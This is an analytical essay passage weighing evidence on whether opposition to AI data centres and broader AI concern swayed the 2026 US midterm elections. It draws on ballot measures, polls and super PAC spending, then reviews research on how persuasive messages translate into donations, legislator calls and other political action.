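Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. PBS News (2026) reports in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* that Democrats who took hard-line positions against the centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held.

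The clearest evidence that opinion turned into votes comes from ballot measures, because people voted on the issue itself. Voters backed limits on data centres in 40 of 41 cases, according to *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), a Talking Points Memo article by survey researchers. The count is slightly inflated because it includes a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage. Opposition may also have been strongest in the places that held such votes.

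Those votes are much weaker evidence of concern about AI risk, because a person can vote against a data centre over its noise and have no opinion about superintelligence. In August the same researchers asked 1,000 Americans about data centres, and 65% opposed having them in their communities. When respondents explained their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry.

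It is harder to tell whether the issue decided races between candidates. Among opponents of data centres in the survey, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. Some of that gap would exist even if the issue changed no one's vote, because opposition was 76% among Democrats, 67% among independents and 52% among Republicans. If the three groups were equal in size, 39% of opponents would be Democrats and 27% Republicans. Opponents were still more likely to plan to vote Democratic after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. However, people who had already decided to vote for a Democrat may have adopted a position that Democrats were campaigning on.

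In exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), large majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their community. But those voters may have chosen candidates for other reasons. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) also describes a strong national swing to the Democrats, which would have helped Democratic candidates who opposed data centres regardless of what they said on the issue.

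The super PACs' results are even weaker evidence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without it. NDTV Profit reported that 41 of the 48 candidates it supported won, with two races still uncalled, compared with ten of Public First's 17. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

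Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future's own explanation is that money has more effect in primaries, where it can make a candidate known and influence their approach to AI policy. Both explanations can be true, and the results don't show whether either is.

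The most striking defeat was Darline Graham's in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, the Republican senator, but she lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The nickname and the donations may have hurt Graham, but her weakness may also have caused the spending. The money came in the final weeks, and donors rarely rush millions to a senator in a safe state unless she is already in trouble.

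The Bores race is also a poor test of voters' views on AI rules, because no prominent candidate in that primary opposed regulation. Stan reports that Public First spent about $15 million on Bores's side, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him, and that he lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

### From concern to action

By election day, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, but AI had ranked well below the economy among voters' priorities. Concern affected votes most visibly on data centres, where the harm was local and people could vote yes or no on a ballot measure. People worried about extinction have no comparable measure to vote on. For that worry to decide their vote, they have to know where candidates stand, find a real difference between them, and care about it more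 than about prices or health care.

Changing what people intend to do changes their behaviour by a smaller amount. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that had successfully changed people's intentions. On average, intentions moved by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. A message that makes people say they will sign a petition or call a legislator should therefore change their behaviour perhaps half as much as their intentions, and less if the task is inconvenient.

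Messages that increase concern may not increase donations. None of the ten climate messages that Voelkel and colleagues tested increased donations, although six changed attitudes. In *American Insecurity* (2015), the political scientist Adam Seth Levine argues, partly from experiments, that reminding people of their own economic insecurity can make them less willing to give money or time to a cause, because it also reminds them that they have little to spare. If this holds for AI, a warning about layoffs could increase concern but reduce donations from the people it worries most. Nobody appears to have tested this.

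A campaign needs far fewer people to influence legislators through phone calls than through votes. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) reports a field experiment in Michigan in which an advocacy campaign had constituents phone randomly chosen state legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. The effect on an AI law might be smaller, because bullying is less contested than AI regulation and no industry was threatening to spend millions against the bill's supporters. But the result means that a campaign could matter politically by getting a few thousand people to act, even if a national poll showed no change.

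An experiment on AI messages could measure their effect on political action directly by offering every participant a working form to write to their representative and counting how many send it. Such actions are rare, so the study would need many participants and be expensive. If 2% of the control group wrote and a message raised that to 3%, detecting the difference would take about 3,900 people per group.
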